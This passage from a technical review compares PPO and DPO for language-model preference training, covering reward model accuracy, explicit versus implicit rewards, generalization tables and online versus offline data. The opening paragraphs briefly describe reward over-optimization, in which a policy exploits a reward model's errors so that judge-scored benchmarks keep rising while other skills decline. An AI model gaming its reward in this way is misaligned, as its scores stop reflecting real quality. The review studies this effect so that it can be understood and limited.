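Their KL experiments show how over-optimization affects benchmark scores. AlpacaEval 2 scores were highest at the weakest penalty, while GSM8K scores dropped. Since GPT-4 produced both the training labels and the AlpacaEval judgments, optimizing the reward harder kept raising AlpacaEval 2 scores after it had begun to damage other skills. The three-pass run with the 70B reward model also fits this pattern, since its AlpacaEval 2 scores kept rising after GSM8K and IFEval had peaked. MMLU scores hardly changed.

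Over-optimization limits how much any reward model can improve the policy, because training has to stop before the damage outweighs the gains. A reward model with fewer errors should therefore allow harder training and produce a better final policy. Ivison and colleagues used a weaker penalty with the 70B reward model, but the average still rose by only 0.6 points. If over-optimization was the main obstacle, the larger reward model did little to reduce it.

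If low variance is making the policy learn too slowly, it needs more training or a weaker penalty. Over-optimization, in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors, calls for the opposite. Weakening the penalty clearly made results worse for the 13B reward model, so low variance was probably not the problem.

### Seventeen reward models and one policy

Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same policy, the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, with 17 different reward models. They found that the policy's results depended even less on the reward model's accuracy. The policy averaged 54.1 across nine benchmarks before training, and DPO on the same preference data reached 60.3. In most categories of RewardBench 2, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores about 25%.

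| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 average | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family as the policy, decent accuracy | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same family, poor accuracy | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Same family, trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

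Improving a very bad reward model helps the trained policy a lot, but the gains stop above a RewardBench 2 score of about 50. Replacing a reward model that scored 6.1 with one that scored 42.0 raised the PPO average by more than 18 points. Among the nine decent reward models, the RewardBench 2 score correlates at about 0.7 with the best-of-16 average and about −0.3 with the PPO average, although neither figure is precise with only nine models. The reward model that scored 49.8 produced a slightly better policy than the one that scored 68.7.

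Part of this plateau may come from how Malik and colleagues chose the results. For each reward model, they reported the best checkpoint over a range of settings, so the result for a weak reward model could come from an early checkpoint, before the policy had learned to exploit it. A developer who trained for a fixed time might see larger differences between reward models.

Ivison and colleagues' reward models were probably all past the point where a better reward model improves the policy much. Even the weakest one improved the SFT model's responses by 5.8 points at best-of-16, so the 13B reward model may already have been good enough for PPO.

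### When the reward model and the policy don't match

The three reward models built from Llama 3.1 Instruct had the highest accuracy and best-of-16 scores of all 17, but PPO with them improved on the starting policy by at most 2.3 points. Two of them had the same training data, learning rate and number of passes as a Tülu-based reward model, but the policies trained with them scored 54.5 and 55.8, compared with 60.4 for the policy trained with the Tülu-based one. The main difference was the network that each reward model started from. Llama 3.1 Instruct was still distantly related to the policy, since Meta and the Allen Institute built Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tülu 3 from the same base model. Malik and colleagues repeated these runs with a weaker KL penalty, and the gap remained.

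The Llama-based reward models were the best at choosing among the policy's own responses in best-of-16, so a reward model from another family can judge those responses well. The trouble in training must therefore come from something best-of-16 doesn't test. The scores may be too close together to train on, or they may become unreliable once training has changed the policy. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models give slightly higher scores to responses from the model they were built from. This could push a Tülu policy toward responses like those of Llama 3.1 Instruct, though they did not test whether this causes the loss.

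Reward models that had not been trained on the PPO prompts also did worse, by about two points. Neither mismatch explains the small gains that Ivison and colleagues got, because all four of their reward models started from Tülu 2, like the policy, and were trained on UltraFeedback, which supplied the PPO prompts.

### Larger differences when people do the judging

Averages over standard benchmarks may also miss improvements that users would notice. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) compared reward models by asking people which of the resulting policies they preferred. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models scored every response. For each reward model, the highest-scoring response to a prompt became the chosen one, and a response at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. The researchers then used DPO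 to train one policy on each reward model's pairs and put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena, where visitors cast 12,190 votes.

| Reward model that labelled the pairs | Parameters | Arena score of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 70B | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 7B | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 8B | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 8B | 1189 |
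| None (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) | | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 8B | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 27B | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 20B | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 340B | 1172 |

The best reward model raised the 8B policy's score by 38 points, closing about three quarters of its gap to Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which scored 1228 in the same vote. A 38-point lead means winning about 55% of direct comparisons. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. Four of the nine reward models brought no improvement, so whether preference training improved this policy depended on the choice of reward model.

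A reward model's size did not predict how well it worked. The largest reward model ranked last, InternLM2's 7B version beat its 20B version by 31 points, and the two Athene models were too close to rank. Ivison and colleagues likewise found that a much larger reward model need not produce a much better policy. ArmoRM, which Razin and colleagues used as their ground truth, ranked only fifth, so its scores are an imperfect measure of what people prefer.

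RewardBench scores correlated *negatively* with the outcome among these nine reward models. The best predictor was accuracy on a separate set of human votes from Chatbot Arena. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77, which rose to 0.80 when they counted mainly the kinds of prompt on which a reward model did worst. They suggest that the policy can exploit a weakness in any one area during training. But the votes used to measure accuracy came from the same website as those used to judge the policies, so some of the correlation may reflect the tastes of its visitors.

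Accuracy predicted the outcome much better in Frick and colleagues' experiment than in Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, and the training method may be part of the reason. Frick and colleagues' reward model only ranked responses, and DPO never used the scores. A reward model with correct rankings and very low score variance would have produced the same pairs as one with the same rankings and widely spread scores.

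## Do explicit reward models judge unfamiliar responses better than DPO's implicit reward?

PPO's explicit reward model and DPO's implicit reward learn from the same preference pairs with the same loss. If the explicit model ranks unfamiliar responses more accurately, that could explain part of the gap between DPO and PPO.

The accuracy of the implicit reward matters even though ordinary DPO never uses it to score new responses. The implicit reward ranks one response above another if training has multiplied the first one's probability by a larger factor. So if it ranks two unfamiliar responses wrongly, training has shifted the policy's odds toward the worse one.

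### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar datasets

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained explicit and implicit reward models from instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. They trained each one on a single dataset (UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF or Chatbot Arena), then measured its accuracy on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five others. The five were Nectar, the other two training sets, a set of human judgments about summaries, and WebGPT, in which people compared long answers to questions from Reddit.

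The table averages their results over the three training sets.

| Starting model | Familiar data, explicit | Familiar data, implicit | Unfamiliar data, explicit | Unfamiliar data, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 74.5% | 73.4% | 64.0% | 60.3% |
| Gemma 7B | 77.8% | 78.8% | 67.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.6% | 77.8% | 67.3% | 64.1% |

On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the explicit model won 52% of the comparisons, so the two were about even. On the other datasets, it won more than 90%. Lin and colleagues report that the implicit reward's accuracy on these datasets was lower by 3 percentage points on average and by 7 at most.

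Both kinds of reward model did much worse on unfamiliar data. Average accuracy fell from 76.6% to 66.3% for explicit models and from 76.7% to 63.5% for implicit ones. The change of dataset therefore lowered accuracy more than the type of reward did. But guessing would score 50%, so on unfamiliar data the implicit models' advantage over chance was about a sixth smaller than the explicit models'.

The 90% figure seems to be based on averages over several datasets, since the results on single datasets are more mixed. With Gemma 2B, the explicit reward model was more accurate in 11 of the 15 comparisons on unfamiliar datasets. After training on Chatbot Arena, the implicit reward was about 1 point more accurate than the explicit one on UltraFeedback and Nectar, which also consist largely of chat. After training on HH-RLHF, the implicit reward was about 5 points less accurate on Nectar and Chatbot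 Arena.

Moving to another dataset usually changes both the prompts and the responses, so Lin and colleagues also tested each change separately with Gemma 2B. For prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, with judgments from the same labellers. For response shift, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had two versions of Llama 3 8B write new responses, which GPT-4 judged. The explicit reward model was more accurate in both tests. Response shift more closely resembles PPO, where the policy writes its own responses.

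The explicit reward models were trained for one pass over the data, while the DPO models were trained for two passes at a fifth of the learning rate. The researchers chose both settings by accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, which is a fair way to compare performance on familiar data. But the second pass may have fitted the DPO models more closely to quirks of their training set, which could explain some of their deficit on unfamiliar data.

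### Does the more accurate reward train a better policy?

To find out, Lin and colleagues used iterative DPO, a form of online DPO that works in rounds. They first trained Gemma 2B with DPO on UltraFeedback. In each later round, the current policy generated eight responses to every prompt in a new set, and a reward model scored them. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt became the chosen and rejected responses for that round's DPO training.

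One series of rounds used an explicit reward model trained on UltraFeedback, and the other used the implicit reward of the first DPO model. Both started from the same policy and used the same prompts and loss. The table gives the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate against GPT-4.

| Reward used for scoring | Starting model | After DPO | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 5.88% | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
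| Implicit | 5.88% | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

The explicit reward added 3.8 points to the first DPO model's win rate, while the implicit reward added 1.0. Nothing else differed between the two series, so this is unusually direct evidence that the choice of reward can affect the policy.

The difference may have another cause besides the implicit reward's poorer judgment of unfamiliar responses. DPO's derivation implies that a DPO-trained policy is already optimal for its own implicit reward, given the original $\beta$ and reference model. Labels from that reward can push the policy further in the same direction, but they add no new information about which responses are better. A separately trained reward model makes different errors, so its labels can correct some of the policy's.

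The experiment also covers only one small model and one benchmark, without error bars. A 2.7-point difference on AlpacaEval 2 alone would change Ivison and colleagues' overall average by only 0.15 points. Their PPO runs are another reason for caution, because much more accurate reward models barely changed the policy.

### How one training step changes the two rewards

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the cause of the accuracy gap. They trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same language models, with the same data, loss and learning rate, so the reward models differed only in how they computed the score. Lin also led the 2024 study, so the two papers are not fully independent.

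When a language model reads a prompt and a response, it computes a hidden representation, a long list of numbers that encodes the text so far. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. An explicit reward model takes the representation of the whole text, $h(x,y)$, and computes its inner product with a list of trained weights, $u$:

$$r_{\text{explicit}}(x,y)=\langle u,\,h(x,y)\rangle$$

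Suppose training takes one small step on a preference pair with prompt $x$, chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$. Razin and colleagues worked out how this step changes the score of some other response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$. To keep the mathematics manageable, they assumed that the representations stay fixed and that only the final layer learns. For an explicit reward model, the change is

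$$\Delta r_{\text{explicit}}(\bar x,\bar y)=\eta\,g\,\big\langle h(\bar x,\bar y),\;h(x,y_c)-h(x,y_r)\big\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the probability the model still gives to the wrong order. The new response's reward rises if its representation is more closely aligned with that of the chosen response than with that of the rejected one. Its exact words affect the reward only through this representation.

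For an implicit reward, the change is approximately

$$\Delta r_{\text{implicit}}(\bar x,\bar y)\approx\eta\,g\,\beta^2\Big[\sum_{k,l}\rho_{kl}(y_c)\,\langle \bar h_k,h^c_l\rangle-\sum_{k,l}\rho_{kl}(y_r)\,\langle \bar h_k,h^r_l\rangle\Big]$$

The sums pair every token of the new response with every token of the chosen and rejected responses. The representations $\bar h_k$, $h^c_l$ and $h^r_l$ encode the text before each of those tokens. The factor $\rho_{kl}$ is positive if the two tokens are the same. If they differ, it is likely to be negative when each would have been plausible in the other's place. As a result, raising the reward of one response can lower the reward of another that has the same meaning but uses different words.

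For example, suppose a language model can answer with one word, "yes", "sure", "no" or "never", and is trained to prefer "yes" to "no". The network gives each word a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Suppose training raises the logit for "yes" by 1 and lowers the logit for "no" by 1.

| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Change in log-probability |
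|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.40 | 0.70 | +0.55 |
| sure | 0.30 | 0.19 | −0.45 |
| no | 0.20 | 0.05 | −1.45 |
| never | 0.10 | 0.06 | −0.45 |

"Sure" loses probability even though it means the same as "yes". Its log-probability changes by the same amount as that of "never", so the implicit reward is the same for both. An explicit reward model can score them differently if the representation of "sure" resembles that of "yes" and the representation of "never" resembles that of "no".

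Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this result for one-token responses and fixed representations. The implicit reward's accuracy is exactly 50% on pairs of tokens that did not appear among the training responses, however long training lasts. The explicit reward model can do better, because after enough training it correctly ranks every pair that the maximum-margin separator ranks correctly. This separator is the dividing line that leaves the widest gap between the chosen and rejected representations in the training data.

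These assumptions are far from ordinary training, which updates the whole network and uses responses of hundreds of tokens. Two long English responses nearly always share some words, so a complete failure to generalize is less likely. The researchers therefore trained all the parameters in their experiments.

### The same answers in different words

Their simplest experiment used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four chosen responses that agree, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four rejected responses that disagree, such as "My judgement: no". They trained both kinds of reward model on 80 prompts, starting from four language models with about 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They then tested the reward models on paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope".

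Both kinds of reward model scored 1.00 on the original responses, including those for 40 prompts they had not seen in training. On the paraphrases, the explicit models still scored 1.00, while the implicit ones scored 0.022 for training prompts and 0.019 for new ones. Changing the learning rate and $\beta$ gave similar results.

Guessing would score 0.5, so a score near zero means the implicit reward almost always preferred the response that disagreed. The negative values of $\rho$ explain how training can cause this reversal. Making "yes" more likely takes probability away from "certainly" in similar contexts, while making "no" less likely leaves more for "nope".

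The wording of this test may have made the reversal more extreme. Both paraphrased chosen responses begin with "My", as do half of the original rejected responses but none of the original chosen ones, so training would tend to make "My" less likely at the start of an answer. This is the kind of token-level cue that the theory describes, but it makes 0.02 a poor estimate of how an implicit reward would perform on paraphrases of ordinary text.

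### New wording and new subjects

Razin and colleagues then ran larger experiments with real preference data and six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They distinguish two ways test responses can be unfamiliar. In a token-level shift, the words change but the meaning stays similar. In a domain shift, the subject or task changes, for example from general chat to maths.

They trained one set of reward models on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs. For token-level shifts, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the UltraFeedback test responses, with as little overlap in wording as possible, and translate them into French and Spanish. For the domain shift, they used maths and code problems. They trained a second set of reward models on 1,000 pairs of maths solutions from the RewardMATH dataset. For these models, they treated RewardBench's maths pairs as a token-level shift, and chat and code as domain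 shifts.

The table gives accuracy and the average reward margin, the absolute difference between the two scores in a pair. The researchers divided each margin by the standard deviation of that model's scores to put the models on a common scale.

| Training data | Test data | Accuracy, explicit | Accuracy, implicit | Margin, explicit | Margin, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | In-distribution | 0.752 | 0.646 | 1.014 | 0.813 |
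| UltraFeedback | Token-level shift | 0.665 | 0.602 | 0.976 | 0.763 |
| UltraFeedback | Domain shift | 0.621 | 0.720 | 0.807 | 0.726 |
| RewardMATH | In-distribution | 0.971 | 0.972 | 1.602 | 1.377 |
| RewardMATH | Token-level shift | 0.988 | 0.515 | 1.667 | 1.035 |
| RewardMATH | Domain shift | 0.505 | 0.517 | 0.755 | 0.604 |

After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit models were 6.3 points more accurate than DPO's implicit reward under token-level shift, but 9.9 points less accurate under domain shift. Explicit models did better when the wording or language changed, but not when the subject changed, so the claim that they generalize better out of distribution is too broad.

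The maths-trained models give the clearest evidence that implicit rewards rely on exact wording. Explicit and implicit rewards were both almost perfect on held-out RewardMATH pairs, but the implicit rewards fell almost to chance on RewardBench's maths pairs. The UltraFeedback results are less clear. Under token-level shift, the explicit models' accuracy dropped by 8.7 points, compared with 4.4 for the implicit ones. Paraphrasing alone lowered the accuracy of each kind by about 6.5 points. The explicit models remained more accurate because they had started 10.6 points ahead on the original test set. Razin and colleagues attribute that initial lead to the implicit rewards' reliance on exact wording too, since ordinary test responses also express familiar kinds of content in new words.

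Lin and colleagues found no such initial lead on familiar data. Even when they trained on UltraFeedback, the explicit models were ahead by less than 2 points on average. The amount of training data may explain the difference, because they used far more of UltraFeedback than the 2,000 pairs in the newer study. A larger set of responses covers more ways to say the same thing, so fewer wordings are unfamiliar to the implicit reward. If this is the reason, the penalty for relying on exact tokens should shrink as the preference dataset grows, though neither study tested this directly.

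The implicit rewards' advantage under domain shift also varies between tests. On RewardBench, the implicit rewards scored 0.737 on maths pairs and 0.830 on code pairs, while the explicit models scored 0.513 (near chance) and 0.754. On RewardMATH, both scored about 0.59. The maths-trained models mostly scored below 0.5 on chat, so neither kind had learned anything useful for chat.

Lin and colleagues had earlier found the opposite for one model. With Gemma 2B trained on UltraFeedback, the explicit reward scored 83.0% in RewardBench's reasoning category (maths and code), and the implicit reward scored 71.7%. After training on Chatbot Arena, the implicit reward did better, scoring 73.6% against 62.0% for the explicit one. The outcome under domain shift seems to depend a lot on the training data. Token-level reliance predicts only that explicit models should lose their special advantage when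 the subject changes. It does not explain why implicit ones should sometimes be better, and Razin and colleagues leave this open.

When PPO uses the same prompts as the labelled data, the token-level results are probably more relevant, because the policy's new responses usually address the same subjects in different words. If a developer adds maths or coding prompts but uses a reward model trained on chat, the setting is closer to the domain-shift tests, where an explicit reward model has no reliable advantage.

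The explicit models also had larger margins in every row of the table, even where they were less accurate. Larger margins could help PPO independently of accuracy, since a wider spread of scores can speed up training. However, the researchers measured these margins on the test pairs, not on responses sampled from a policy.

### Is the implicit reward worse because the model must also write?

Another explanation for the accuracy gap is that a DPO-trained model must use the same probabilities to judge responses and to write them, while an explicit reward model only has to judge them. Recognizing a correct answer is often easier than producing one. If a DPO-trained model had to learn to write correct answers in order to recognize them, its implicit reward should be least accurate on tasks where writing a correct answer is much harder than checking it.

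Razin and colleagues prove that a model can learn to judge responses well while still rarely writing correct ones. The implicit reward compares a response's new probability with its old one, so a response can score highly and still be very unlikely. It can score every correct response at least $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one even if the total probability of writing a correct response rises by no more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\delta=0.2$, that factor is about 7.4. If the reference model would write a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the trained model could judge perfectly and still succeed fewer than eight times in a billion.

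They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy because it only requires following its connections, but computer scientists know of no efficient general method for finding a Hamiltonian cycle.

The researchers generated random networks of ten points, each with at least one such cycle. The chosen response listed the points in an order that formed a valid cycle, and the rejected response listed them in an order that did not. They trained both kinds of reward model from Pythia-1B on 1,000 networks and tested them on 200 more.

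| | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training networks | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Accuracy on test networks | 0.980 | 0.993 |
| Correct cycles written | Not applicable | 0 |

The implicit reward was slightly more accurate than the explicit one, although its language model wrote no correct cycles when sampled once per network. This does not rule out a small chance of success. But if the model had to learn to write cycles before it could judge them, it would not have reached 99% accuracy while failing every attempt to write one.

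This experiment measures reward accuracy, so it does not settle whether the difficulty of writing good answers limits DPO-trained policies. A policy could recognize a correct cycle and still be unable to write one. Razin and colleagues accept that the difference between checking and writing may help explain why DPO and RLHF produce different policies.

They also tested two smaller differences between the rewards, using Llama 3.1 8B. An explicit reward model normally uses only the representation at the end of the response, while the implicit reward depends on the representations at every token. Training an explicit model on the average of the representations across the response did not remove its advantage under token-level shift. Removing the reference model's probability from the implicit reward did not close the gap either.

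Results from another type of explicit reward model support the token-level explanation. This type reads the prompt and response, is asked whether the response is correct, and uses its probability of answering "Yes" as the reward. After training on RewardMATH, it scored 0.918 on RewardBench's maths pairs, compared with 0.515 for the implicit reward. So the implicit reward is vulnerable because it adds up the probabilities of the response's own words, not merely because it uses token probabilities.

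### A newer comparison and proposed repairs

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a benchmark from a different group, gives a further comparison. It tests whether reward models can adapt to what a user asks for. Each item has four responses in different styles and a set of prompts, each written so that one response fits it best. One prompt might ask for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another for an explanation suited to teenagers.

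Tülu 3 8B has both an explicit reward model and a DPO-trained version built on the same underlying model. The explicit reward model chose the better response in 62.7% of pairs, compared with 55.4% for the implicit reward. When choosing the best of all four responses, the explicit model was right 39.3% of the time and the implicit reward 31.1%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The explicit model did better in all four subject areas: chat, writing, reasoning and safety.

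This fits the earlier evidence but is not a controlled replication. Zhou and Li evaluated finished models and do not say whether the models' training data matched, so differences in the data could explain some of the 7-point gap. The test also measures how well a response's style suits the prompt, so it doesn't separate token-level shift from domain shift.

In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) tried to repair the implicit reward and looked at which tokens contribute most to it. After DPO on Llama 3.1 8B, the change in log-probability for most tokens lay between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest value in a response was typically around −10. One such token cancels the effect of 100 tokens that each gained 0.1, so the implicit reward of a long response can depend heavily on a few tokens.

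Their method, N-DPO, discourages the chosen and rejected responses from losing probability together. It adds this penalty to a length-normalized DPO loss:

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)+\bar\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)+\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)^2$$

The bars mark probabilities adjusted for the response's length, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the two responses have the same combined probability as under the reference model. Training can then move probability from the rejected response to the chosen one without moving it to responses outside the pair.

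N-DPO improved the implicit reward's accuracy on some datasets but not all. With Llama 3.1 8B trained on UltraFeedback, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.2% on UltraFeedback and from 68.2% to 75.0% on HelpSteer2, which the model had not seen in training. On HH-RLHF, also unseen, it fell from 59.6% to 58.7%. The policy's length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 21.7% to 25.0%. Im and colleagues compared N-DPO only with other methods that use implicit rewards, so it is unclear how much of the gap with explicit reward models it closes.

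A related problem appears when developers use implicit rewards to judge each step of a solution. DPO trains only the total reward of a complete response, so different ways of dividing that total among its tokens fit the training labels equally well. If the rewards for two steps must add up to 2, for example, they could be 1 and 1, or 3 and −1, which would mark the second step as bad. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) also warns that token-level implicit rewards often generalize poorly and proposes scoring whole turns of a conversation instead.

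Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, keep the log ratio but train it on every partial solution. Training raises the score at every point in a solution if the final answer is correct and lowers it if the answer is wrong. A partial solution's score then reflects how likely it is to lead to a correct answer. On ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in reasoning steps, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored 39.1, compared with 27.8 for a DPO-trained reward model. Accuracy at choosing among complete responses improved much less, from 25.1% to 28.1%.

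The better step scores also improved policy training. With GRPO, a policy gradient method that compares several responses to the same prompt, replacing the DPO-trained reward model with the new one raised average accuracy over eight attempts from 14.0% to 16.3%. Gao and colleagues conclude that the log ratio is not inherently a bad reward, and that its reliability depends on what developers train it to represent.

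## How much of the gap comes from fresh responses and extra prompts?

PPO learns from fresh responses and ordinary DPO from fixed ones, but this difference is separate from the loss. Online DPO keeps the DPO loss and applies it to pairs of fresh responses that a scorer, usually a reward model, has ranked. Adding it to the comparison divides the gap into two parts:

$$\text{PPO} - \text{offline DPO} = (\text{online DPO} - \text{offline DPO}) + (\text{PPO} - \text{online DPO})$$

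One part of the gap is the effect of fresh responses when the loss stays the same. The other is the effect of the loss when both methods use fresh responses. The gap separates cleanly into these two parts only if every run uses the same scorer for its responses.

### Fixed or fresh responses, with either loss

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with offline DPO, online DPO and GRPO, a relative of PPO that has no value model, and kept the scorer the same across the three methods. On maths problems, the scorer was a program that compared the final answer with a known one. On ordinary chat requests, it was Athene-RM-8B, which came second of nine in Frick and colleagues' test with human voters. For offline DPO, the starting model wrote all the responses.

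| | DPO loss | Policy gradient loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed responses | MATH500: 53.7; AlpacaEval 2: 39.4 | No standard method |
| Fresh responses | MATH500: 58.7; AlpacaEval 2: 62.8 | MATH500: 58.1; AlpacaEval 2: 59.1 |

The starting model scored 47.4 on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, and 32.0 on AlpacaEval 2, measured as a length-controlled win rate with GPT-4o as the judge. With the DPO loss, fresh responses added 5.0 points on MATH500 and 23.4 on AlpacaEval 2. With fresh responses, switching from the DPO loss to GRPO lowered the scores by 0.6 points on MATH500 and 3.7 on AlpacaEval 2.

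The cell for a policy gradient loss with fixed responses is empty because PPO and GRPO rely on the policy's own recent samples. Their clipped updates assume that each token's probability is still close to what it was when the response was sampled, which would often be false for old responses from other models. The nearest experiments use samples that are a few updates old. The table therefore can't show whether fixed responses would hurt a policy gradient loss more than they hurt DPO.

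Results on the other benchmarks are similar. In the semi-online runs below, Lanchantin and colleagues updated the copy of the model that writes the responses only once every 10 training steps.

| Benchmark | Offline DPO | Semi-online DPO | Online DPO | GRPO | Share of the gap that online DPO closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 53.7 | 57.2 | 58.7 | 58.1 | 114% |
| NuminaMath | 36.4 | 39.4 | 39.6 | 38.8 | 133% |
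| AMC23 | 28.8 | 31.4 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 85% |
| AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 53.2 | 81.6 | 83.1 | 75.2 | 136% |
| AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o as judge | 39.4 | 61.1 | 62.8 | 59.1 | 119% |
| Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 38.3 | 59.4 | 60.1 | 55.0 | 131% |
| Arena-Hard, GPT-4o as judge | 38.2 | 43.0 | 50.4 | 54.3 | 76% |

(The paper's main table of chat results appears to have two column headings swapped. The scores here follow a later table that repeats some of them.)

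A share above 100% means online DPO beat GRPO. The shares are rough, because each divides one noisy difference by another. On AMC23, a small set of competition problems, the standard error of a single score is about 5 points. The published error estimates cover only variation from sampling or judging answers, not variation between training runs. Still, online DPO closed at least three quarters of the gap on every benchmark, and neither method was consistently ahead in what remained. On Arena-Hard, which loss scored higher depended on the judge.

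Two further experiments on the maths problems suggest that the loss matters little once the responses are fresh. GRPO learns from every response it samples, while online DPO normally uses only two. Lanchantin and colleagues gave DPO every pair of a correct and an incorrect response, then combined the DPO loss with GRPO's. Neither change made a substantial difference to the reward. This fits Li's ranking, in which the choice between online and offline methods mattered far more than the exact loss.

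In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a language model label fresh responses during training. On several tasks, human raters also preferred this online approach to both RLHF and the offline versions of DPO-type methods. The labelling model, as well as the loss, may have contributed to the win over RLHF.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) compared DPO with PPO on safety and code in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* According to Ivison and colleagues, Xu and Fu's team found that DPO did poorly on data unlike the starting model's own output. PPO and a semi-online version of DPO both did better, so some of what offline DPO loses can be recovered without switching to PPO.

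### Why is the gap so much smaller in Ivison and colleagues' runs?

In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, PPO led DPO by only 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 0.7 on their overall average. Such a small lead on AlpacaEval 2 is strange if fresh responses can add more than 20 points on that benchmark.

One likely reason is that many of the UltraFeedback responses in their offline data, including GPT-4's, are better than anything the policy would write. DPO trains on these responses directly, while PPO learns from them only through a reward model. Switching from DPO to PPO therefore replaces good examples from other models with fresh examples from the policy. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, offline DPO learned from the starting model's own responses, so it lacked this advantage.

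The two studies also used different scorers. Lanchantin and colleagues used an answer checker for maths and a strong public reward model for chat. Ivison and colleagues trained each reward model in their DPO–PPO comparison on the same preference pairs they used for DPO. Fresh responses help more when the scorer can supply information that the offline pairs lack.

So we can't assume that the large effect in the newer study applies to the older one. Nobody ran online DPO on Tülu 2 with the same five datasets and reward models, which would show how much of the 0.7-point gap comes from fresh responses. The newer results make it plausible that fresh responses account for most of PPO's advantage, though losing GPT-4's text may have cancelled some of their benefit.

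### What a fixed dataset leaves undetermined

The usual theoretical explanation for the benefit of fresh responses is coverage, the range of responses in the training data. For example, suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the dataset contains one pair, in which A is chosen over B, so C doesn't appear.

| Response | Reference model | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
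| A (chosen) | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| B (rejected) | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| C (not in the data) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

Both policies make A four times as likely as B, so they have the same DPO loss (0.63 with $\beta = 0.1$). But policy 2 generates C nine times out of ten, and nobody has judged C. If C is nonsense, policy 2 is useless, and the DPO loss doesn't distinguish it from the good policy.

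PPO distinguishes between them in two ways. Policy 2 soon samples C, and the reward model scores it. The KL penalty also distinguishes them, even without a reward model, because PPO measures it on the policy's own responses. The KL divergence from the reference model is 0.15 for policy 1 and 1.17 for policy 2. In DPO, $\beta$ restrains the policy only through the responses in the dataset. The derivation showing that DPO is equivalent to the KL-penalized objective assumes data covering every response the policy might give, and no real dataset comes close to that.

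As Pan and colleagues showed, DPO would have no direct way to learn C if it were the best answer, because C is missing from its training data. An online method could sample C and reinforce it, but only if the policy occasionally produces C and the reward model scores it highly, even though C was missing from the reward model's training data too.

Policy 2 is an extreme case, but probability does move to unseen responses in practice. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) found that DPO training made both the chosen and the rejected responses less likely in a small Pythia model. With Mistral 7B and UltraFeedback, the chosen responses became more likely. The researchers think the larger model and the clearer differences between the UltraFeedback responses explain this.

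### Is coverage enough?

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested five explanations for the gap, including coverage. They used IPO, a close relative of DPO that pulls the margin between the chosen and rejected responses toward a fixed target. The online and offline versions used the same loss and differed only in where the responses came from, so PPO's value model and clipping can't explain the gap between them.

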